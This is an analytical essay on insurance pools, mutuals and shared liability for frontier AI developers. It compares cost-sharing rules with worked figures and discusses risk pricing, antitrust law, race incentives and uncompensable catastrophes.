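Stetler's pool would be easier to price than Trout's mutual because it would handle more claims, but developers could probably pay many of those claims themselves. The government would bear most of the extreme losses, which developers could not pay for, so Stetler's scheme would do little to prevent catastrophes unless the government charged dangerous developers more or set conditions for its support.

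Another proposal, from 2026, would create separate pools, modeled on shipowners' clubs, for financial services, health care and human resources. Companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them would both contribute, which would bring in people who know how a hospital or a bank uses a model. However, a flaw in one widely used model could cause claims on all three pools at once. Shipowners' clubs rarely have this problem, because a wreck in one place does not sink ships elsewhere.

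### Pricing a risk with no history

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can make AI safer, because insurers largely failed to improve computer security. In 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding cyber insurance, many people hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the market grew, but insurers still did not know what to require, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

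Insurers often could not learn even from their own claims. The lawyers who oversaw investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because they feared the record would help people suing the customer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI, where experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and testing but on little else about how to make systems safe.

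Trout replies that cyber insurers have at least priced their total risk well. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, claims came to 32 cents for each dollar of premiums. Trout attributes the later losses largely to the pandemic, when criminals took advantage of the sudden shift to working from home. This record shows that insurers can stay solvent, which matters for compensation. As Trout concedes, it is weak evidence that insurance prevents harm, because an insurer can charge the right total without knowing which customers are careful.

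Trout still thinks crude premiums would be useful. Premiums that rose with the scale of a developer's operations would discourage the developer from expanding too fast, even if they did not reward safety work. But a $200 million premium is unlikely to slow a company that expects to earn many billions from its next model.

Trout's more hopeful example is nuclear insurance. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, when the latest government estimate was once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. However, insurers add extra to their premiums for profit and uncertainty, so the method probably overstates how likely they thought an accident was. Heyes, who used premiums to estimate the nuclear subsidy, doubted that insurers knew the true odds.

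Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers overlooked the risk of terrorism and usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with uncertain risks they have thought about, but badly with risks they have overlooked. Many may be overlooking AI risks now. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports a RAND study which found that most insurers had not declared whether they cover AI losses.

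Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and has insurers estimate what it would cost them, as AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains. A similar exercise for AI would be cheap and would not require a mutual. It would help insurers estimate the size of a loss, though not its probability.

Red-teaming can supply some of the missing evidence. As Trout notes, testers can attack a working AI model at little cost, which nobody can do with a reactor. They can find out whether a model will help someone write malicious software and whether a new safeguard prevents it, but not how many criminals will try or how much damage the software would do. The mutual could therefore judge whether a developer had become safer more easily than it could set a correct premium, and that judgment matters more for encouraging care.

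### Whether members would be strict with one another

Trout argues that mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer at preventing losses. The members know the business, can't easily hide problems from each other, and all pay when one of them is careless. No single member would control the board.

But an AI mutual might have only five or so members. A company that voted for a strict rule would have to follow it too, and one that criticized a rival's safeguards could expect the same treatment at its next inspection. The members might all prefer a standard they already met. The nuclear industry's experience partly supports this worry, since NEIL, the plant owners' mutual, apparently did nothing effective about Peach Bottom before the government closed it.

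Negligence law could make the problem worse. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout acknowledges that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the common standard low. Suppose only one of five developers used a new safeguard that would prevent some accidents. If the mutual persuaded the other four to adopt it, courts might come to expect it, and any developer that used it badly could then be liable. The mutual might be better off financially if it didn't encourage them to adopt the safeguard.

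Under strict liability, a developer owes damages for harm it causes even if its practices are standard in the industry, so the mutual can reduce claims only by reducing harm or disputing who caused it. Trout recommends strict liability partly for this reason. A mutual set up under today's negligence rules would be a much weaker safety measure.

It would also help if independent directors controlled decisions on standards and inspections, and if the mutual employed its own permanent inspectors instead of relying mainly on borrowed ones. Each change would reduce the inside knowledge that makes a mutual attractive, but would make it harder for rivals to see one another's trade secrets.

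### Private inspectors and public rules

Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should require developers to test their systems, submit to audits and report harm, rather than wait for insurers to do so. In cybersecurity, Congress waited until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. By then the country had lost years of data that would have helped both insurers and regulators.

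A successful mutual could cause a similar delay if legislators decided that the industry was already managing the risk itself. Trout acknowledges this danger but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for instance, lobbied for laws that required airbags. The nuclear industry's history also suggests that companies take private inspectors more seriously when a regulator can shut them down.

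Trout's other reassurance, about insurers lobbying to limit their customers' liability, is weaker because it relies on a study of ordinary insurers. That study found surprisingly little sign that they influenced the major liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. The owners of an AI mutual, however, would be the companies that caused the harm, so they would gain directly from lower liability.

Mandatory insurance would need a public agency capable of deciding which companies the law covered, which catastrophes their policies must include, and whether the mutual could pay claims. Such an agency could also collect incident reports and order audits, so there is little reason to choose between insurance and regulation.

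### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In an AI mutual, the leading developers would share information and enforce common standards, some of which could delay a new model.

AI developers already face this kind of legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed to a slowdown, since calling for one is not the same as agreeing to it.

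The suit has not ended such calls. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limits on developing more powerful models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since renewed their appeals for lawmakers and the industry to restrain AI development (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). A direct agreement to stop building certain models would be much harder to defend in court than shared safety inspections.

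Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been considering a more modest step, which is to update its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to address threats from AI. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Developers would learn from guidance what federal enforcers were likely to challenge, but customers could still sue.

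A mutual would already have some protection because, as Trout points out, the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The Act probably would not cover an agreement on when to release models, which has little to do with insurance. It also does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily turn a company away.

That limit affects the mutual's most important power, which is refusing cover. When an ordinary insurer refuses to cover a building without sprinklers, the owner can look elsewhere. If the law required developers to have insurance and only the mutual sold it, a refusal by its competitors would shut a developer down. A small developer could plausibly claim that they had used safety as an excuse to exclude it. But if every rejected developer could get cover from a fallback pool, the mutual's threat to refuse would be much weaker.

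The best solution would be to let a public agency make the final decision on refusing or canceling a developer's cover. The mutual would have to convince the agency first, and it would publish its standards and apply them equally. The plan needs a new law anyway, which Congress could also use to permit joint inspections, incident reviews and safety research, while keeping the ban on agreements about prices or customers.

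## Five AI developers and one catastrophe: a worked comparison

Suppose five AI developers have $100 billion each, and one of them causes an accident that does $400 billion of harm. Together they could pay for all of it, but how they divide the cost affects how hard each will try to prevent such an accident. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely or expensive a real AI catastrophe would be.

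Making the responsible developer pay everything it has before its rivals pay anything is the best of the ways to divide the cost compared here. That developer then has about as much reason to be careful as it would without a pool, victims get full compensation, and all five developers gain more from sharing safety research. But this rule could make a race to release new models worse, because a developer that held back would still have to pay for its rivals' accidents.

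### Who pays under five rules

The developers could divide the cost in many ways. Five simple rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Liability alone: the responsible developer pays until its money runs out, and nobody else pays.
- Equal sharing: all five developers split the cost of every accident, starting from the first dollar.
- Fixed levy: a fund built from equal yearly payments compensates victims and recovers nothing from the responsible developer.
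- Capped sharing: the responsible developer pays the first $10 billion, and then all five, including that developer, pay up to $20 billion each.
- Responsible developer first: the responsible developer pays everything it has, and the other four split the rest. This is the main version of Friedman's proposal.

The table shows the cost to each party and the chance that any one developer causes the $400 billion accident. That chance comes from the safety curve in earlier sections, which starts at 10% with no safety spending and halves with each additional $1.4 billion.

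| Rule | Responsible developer loses | Each rival loses | Victims left unpaid | Chance of accident | Responsible developer's loss in a $50bn accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100bn | nothing | $300bn | 2% | $50bn |
| Equal sharing | $80bn | $80bn | nothing | 2.5% | $10bn |
| Fixed levy | nothing extra | nothing extra | nothing, if the fund holds $400bn | 10% | nothing extra |
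| Capped sharing | $30bn | $20bn | $290bn | 6.7% | $18bn |
| Responsible developer first | $100bn | $75bn | nothing | 2% | $50bn |

Equal sharing among these five developers weakens the incentive to prevent any accident that costs less than $500 billion, which is all the money they have together. The effect is fairly small for the $400 billion accident, because the responsible developer could have paid only a quarter of the damage anyway. It is much larger for a $50 billion accident, which the developer could have paid for by itself, because sharing reduces its loss by four-fifths.

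Capped sharing resembles the American nuclear pool, and in this example it leaves the public worse off than having no pool. Victims of an accident receive $110 billion instead of $100 billion, but accidents are more than three times as likely. Expected uncompensated harm therefore rises from $6 billion to about $19 billion per developer.

### Research that makes every developer safer

Now suppose that one developer could fund research that cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points at all five companies. Under liability alone, the research would save that developer money only by making its own accidents less likely:

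0.1% × $100 billion = $0.1 billion

If the responsible developer pays first and its rivals pay the rest, the research also protects the developer from four possible bills of $75 billion:

0.1% × ($100 billion + 4 × $75 billion) = $0.4 billion

The developer would therefore pay for a $300 million project that it would otherwise reject. The research would be worth just as much to the developer under equal sharing, since it would owe $80 billion for an accident at any of the five companies. The research would be worth only $110 million to the developer under capped sharing and nothing under a fixed levy.

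The five developers together would save $2 billion, so they would do even better by funding research jointly. Without a pool, they would save only $0.5 billion combined.

Some of this benefit might disappear if safer technology encouraged developers to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled AI labs that decide how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. When Gan made safety research more productive, the labs sped up, which offset 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Shared research still reduced risk, but by less than its effect on a single careful lab would suggest.

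### Audits that make one rival safer

An audit usually makes only one developer safer. When the responsible developer pays first, an audit that cut one developer's chance of an accident by one percentage point would save each of its four rivals $750 million. A rival that paid for the audit alone would therefore get only a quarter of the rivals' combined savings.

Even an audit worth buying for a single rival might not happen. If it cost $500 million, any one of the four would gain $250 million by paying for it, but $750 million if another rival paid. In the game-theoretic solution where all four decide separately and behave alike, each declines to pay 87% of the time, so there is a 58% chance that nobody orders the audit. If they shared the cost, each would pay $125 million and save $750 million.

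Raising the rivals' charges would not be a practical fix. To give a single rival the whole benefit of the audit, the pool would have to charge it the full $300 billion that the responsible developer could not pay. Charging all four that much would cost them $1.2 trillion, more than they have and far more than victims are owed.

*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a similar problem for companies that dump waste at the same landfill. Each additional ton does more damage than the last, so a company that pays in proportion to its waste pays for only part of the damage it adds. Other economists had found a rule that gives every company the right incentive, but it makes the companies pay more in total than the victim lost. A pool that collects only enough to compensate victims will usually give its members too little reason to watch one another.

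### Evidence from lending and finance

Economists have studied this kind of monitoring mostly among small borrowers who guarantee one another's loans. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, analyze how such guarantees can lead borrowers to choose reliable partners and monitor them. Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane (1994), in *Thy Neighbor's Keeper*, modeled credit cooperatives designed to encourage monitoring and tested the model on German records from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Joint-liability Loans Under Moral Hazard* (2000) also presents advantages of monitoring by peers over outsiders, but considers the possibility that borrowers will collude.

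These borrowers often live near one another and can see who is working hard, which AI developers usually cannot.

de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016) found that the best kind of loan depends on the borrowers' social capital, which is roughly the value of the relationships they could lose by letting one another down. Joint liability worked best when borrowers had a moderate amount. With little social capital, individual loans were better, and with a great deal, borrowers might help one another even without a formal guarantee. Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers probably have little to lose by falling out, which is a reason to doubt that shared liability alone would make them cooperate.

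Clearinghouses are a closer comparison, because their members are large financial firms that compete with one another. A clearinghouse guarantees trades, and its members pay into a default fund that covers losses if one of them fails. *Designing Clearinghouse Default Funds* (Capponi, Wang and Zhang, 2018) showed that this arrangement leads members to take too much risk, since each passes part of its possible losses to the others.

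*A Theory of Collateral Requirements for Central Counterparties*, by the same three economists, is more favorable to the default fund. It compares the fund with collateral that covers only the member that posted it, and finds that the shared fund does more to align members' incentives. The findings are compatible, because a shared fund can work better than separate collateral and still leave members taking too much risk. But the second paper is a reason not to judge a pool only by what the responsible developer pays.

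### How accurate risk pricing must be

A pool could also charge each developer for cover in advance, at a price based on its own risk. A perfectly accurate price would fall by the full value of any safety improvement, but a real insurer would notice only some of the improvement.

Let *a* be the fraction of a true change in risk that the price reflects. With full cover, the developer behaves as though it had $400*a* billion at stake. It has $100 billion at stake under liability alone, so full cover makes it more careful only if

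400*a* > 100, or *a* > 1/4

If the developer must still pay the first $100 billion of damage itself, the insurer covers only the other $300 billion. The developer's stake is then

$100 billion + $300*a* billion

which is better than liability alone if the insurer notices any improvement at all.

| Share of the change in risk that the price reflects | Stake with full cover | Chance of accident | Stake if the developer pays the first $100bn | Chance of accident |
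|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 10% | $100bn | 2% |
| 10% | $40bn | 5% | $130bn | 1.5% |
| 25% | $100bn | 2% | $175bn | 1.1% |
| 50% | $200bn | 1% | $250bn | 0.8% |
| All | $400bn | 0.5% | $400bn | 0.5% |

A large retained loss therefore protects against bad pricing. It matters most when insurers are just starting out and can't yet distinguish useful safety work from work that merely looks good in an inspection. If they learned to price the risk perfectly, keeping a retained loss would not change how careful the developer was.

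Full cover makes a developer more careful only if *a*, the share of a change in risk that the price reflects, is larger than the developer's assets divided by the harm. Alphabet's net assets already exceed the cost of the accident, so even perfectly priced cover could not make it more careful. For a developer with $5 billion in assets, full cover would help if the price reflected more than 1/80 of a change in risk. Crude pricing is therefore most useful for developers with the fewest assets.

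Those companies might not be able to afford full cover, however. If a developer with $5 billion had a 2% chance of causing the accident, its cover would cost at least $8 billion. The developer would have to become safer, find more money or leave the industry. That could be a good result if the developer is reckless, but an insurer's misjudgment could also shut out a careful company.

### A sixth developer with $5 billion

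Real AI developers differ in size much more than the five in the example. In 2025 Trout compared companies with annual revenues from less than $10 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. A small company can sometimes build a dangerous model, so suppose a sixth developer with only $5 billion joins the pool and causes the $400 billion accident.

The start-up pays its $5 billion, and the five larger developers pay $79 billion each. On the safety curve, $5 billion is too small a loss to make any safety spending worthwhile, so the start-up has a 10% chance of causing the accident. Each larger developer therefore expects to pay $7.9 billion for the start-up's accidents, more than the $6 billion it expects to pay for accidents at its four larger rivals combined.

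The larger developers would have a strong reason to make the start-up safer. If they gave it $6 billion for safety, they could cut its chance of an accident to 0.5% and save about $37.5 billion in expected charges. But the payment would reward the start-up for being dangerous, and other companies might enter the industry hoping for the same help. The larger developers might prefer to buy the start-up or lobby for a law that excluded it, either of which could reduce competition.

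The pool could instead require every member to hold a minimum level of assets. Trout objects to such rules because they can push struggling companies closer to closing, which may make safety seem even less affordable. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost over time, but only if an insurer will cover the company.

When developers are unequal, a pool has the advantage of giving a rich developer much less reason to put its riskiest project in a subsidiary. The developer might set up a subsidiary with $5 billion, hoping that courts would treat it as a separate company. Under liability alone, this would reduce the developer's possible loss from $100 billion to $5 billion. In the pool, the developer would lose the subsidiary's $5 billion and also owe $79 billion as one of the five larger members. That total of $84 billion is close to what it would have lost by doing the project itself.

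### What the survivors have left

After the first accident, each surviving developer has paid $75 billion and has $25 billion left. If one of the four then causes another $400 billion accident, they have only $100 billion between them, which leaves victims $300 billion short, the same shortfall as without a pool. Capponi and colleagues note that clearinghouses must plan for two members failing at once, but this AI pool would run out of money partway through paying for a second catastrophe.

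The four survivors would also have less reason to be careful. On the safety curve, a developer with $100 billion to lose spends $3.2 billion on safety and has a 2% chance of causing an accident. If it has only $25 billion to lose, it spends $0.4 billion and its chance of causing an accident rises to 8%. The chance that at least one of the four causes a second accident rises from about 8% to 28%. Under liability alone, each survivor would still have $100 billion, and its chance of causing an accident would stay at 2%.

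Kornhauser and Revesz call a similar result the "domino" effect. In their example, one of the two companies using the landfill has no money, so the other has to pay for all the damage. If the second company is rich enough, it becomes more careful than it would be if it paid only its own share. If it has too little money, it dumps as much waste as a company with no money would. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that whether shared or separate liability is better depends on how much money the companies have.

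The effect could begin before the first accident. *Moral Hazard and Repayment Performance Under Group Lending* (2006) simulated borrowers who were liable for one another's loans. They put less effort into their projects than individual borrowers did, and their effort fell further as joint liability increased. This is likely because borrowers who succeeded had to pay for those who failed, which made success worth less.

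AI developers would have the same problem, because recklessness at some companies could make the others less careful. If a developer thought there was an 8% chance that a rival's disaster would come first and cost it $75 billion, it would expect to have $94 billion left to lose in its own accident, instead of $100 billion. That would hardly affect its behavior. But if careless rivals raised that chance to 40%, it would expect to have only $70 billion left to lose, and its own chance of an accident would rise from 2% to 2.9%.

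Capping each rival's payment would reduce the damage to safety incentives. With a $25 billion cap, each rival would have $75 billion left and a 2.7% chance of causing an accident. But victims of the first accident would receive only $200 billion. Money from outside the industry, such as catastrophe bonds or a government guarantee, could increase their compensation without taking more from the rivals.

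Collecting the money in advance would not solve the problem by itself. If every developer put $75 billion into a common fund and could never get it back, each would have only $25 billion left to lose. The payments would need to work more like deposits, which a developer would lose if it caused an accident and get back otherwise.

These calculations leave out how people would react to a catastrophe. Regulators would probably inspect the surviving developers much more closely, and managers who had just seen a rival collapse might become more cautious. The survivors' owners could still lose future profits, too. But a pool that takes three-quarters of the survivors' money makes the industry's safety depend much more on regulators and managers reacting this way.

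### When being first is worth more than the damages

The comparison so far has assumed that each developer chooses between being careful and being careless. In a race, a developer may instead have to choose between releasing a risky model and letting a rival release one. A pool can raise the cost of letting the rival do so.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyzes a race between two players in which the winner takes nearly the whole prize and a disaster harms both equally. Tan found that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to go first, because a player that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails. Damages that fall only on the player that released the system do discourage it from going first.

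This matters for a pool because sharing damages makes a disaster cost the winner and the losers more similar amounts. Suppose that releasing a model costs *I*, and that the model is safe with probability *π*. If it causes a disaster, the developer that released it loses *d*, and a rival that waited loses *w*. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally risky model if it waits will go first when the prize is worth more than

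(*I* + (1 − *π*) × (*d* − *w*)) ÷ *π*

Only the difference between *d* and *w* matters. The table assumes that the release costs $10 billion, that there is a 10% chance of the $400 billion disaster, and that the losers get none of the prize.

| Rule | Developer that goes first loses | Rival that waited loses | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100bn | nothing | $22bn |
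| Equal sharing | $80bn | $80bn | $11bn |
| Fixed levy | nothing extra | nothing extra | $11bn |
| Capped sharing | $30bn | $20bn | $12bn |
| Responsible developer first | $100bn | $75bn | $14bn |

If the developer counted all the harm, it would release the model only for a prize above $56 billion. Every rule sets a much lower threshold, and the highest is $22 billion, under liability alone. Making rivals pay the rest of the damages lowers the threshold to $14 billion, even though the responsible developer still loses everything it has.

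The problem is worse if a developer believes it is safer than its rivals. Suppose it thinks its own model has a 2% chance of causing the disaster and a rival's model has a 10% chance. If the developer that causes the disaster pays first, it expects to lose $2 billion in damages by releasing its model and $7.5 billion by letting the rival go ahead. The pool therefore gives it a $5.5 billion incentive to release first. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium." It might reduce risk if the developer is right, but several competitors could each believe they are safer than the others.

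This result depends on the developer expecting a rival to release an equally dangerous model soon. If no rival would do so while the developer waited, the developer would weigh the full $100 billion, and the pool would not encourage it to race. The pool also makes an agreement to slow down more valuable, because a disaster would cost the five developers a combined $400 billion instead of $100 billion. But each developer could still gain by breaking the agreement.

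Gan models how much charging labs for risk could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, using scenarios that are not forecasts. In the main scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing one. That chance would fall to 33% if each lab took full account of the risk that its own speed added, to 12% if speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, and to 6% if all the labs followed the same speed rule. In a milder scenario that starts at 25%, the chance would fall to about 8% if each lab accounted for its own risk and to 4% under a common rule.

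One lab acting alone reduced the risk much less. When a single lab slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slowed only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%. The chance also rose with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with five.

Accurate insurance premiums would not remove the advantage of being first either, so, as Trout points out, a developer paying them would face much the same choice between speed and safety as before. An insurer could still help by paying for safety research or insisting on minimum safeguards, since it doesn't care which of its customers wins. Trout also doubts that having to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents would change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaved. That is only a guess about two people, but a rival would owe about $80 billion in this example.

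Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to race more directly. In Tan's model, if the loser received a quarter of the prize, the smallest prize worth racing for would double under every rule in the table. If the loser received half, developers would have no reason to race. Tan suggests a windfall clause, under which developers agree in advance that the winner will share its profits. Developers that believed they were about to win would probably be least willing to sign one.

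Governments could also limit how fast all developers move. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no such limit. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, though the audits could make it somewhat safer.

### Harm that leaves nobody to compensate

Since nobody could sue over human extinction, none of the rules above would make the developers pay anything for causing it. Developers could also end up paying nothing for a less extreme disaster if it destroyed the courts or the value of money. If one in five catastrophes did so, a developer that otherwise stood to lose $100 billion in a catastrophe would expect to lose only $80 billion.

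A pool could still reduce these risks indirectly, because some precautions work against disasters of every size. Tan reasons that the same kind of failure to control an AI system could cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and that a developer cannot tell beforehand which. But none of the five rules would reward a precaution that prevented only extinction.

Tan proposes making developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they release a model. A developer would lose its deposit if it released the model without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Losing $10 billion for certain would matter as much to a developer as a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. In the race above, with the responsible developer paying first, the deposit would raise the smallest prize that makes racing with an uncertified model worthwhile from $14 billion to $25 billion.

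A developer that expected to dominate the world economy might still decide that $10 billion was worth paying. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice what each player would lose in the disaster to make the players in a two-player race as cautious as society would want. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe. Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers premiums for risks that no insurer can cover, and spend the money on safety. Both the deposit and the premiums would require someone to judge how dangerous a model was before its release, because it would be too late to do so after an extinction.
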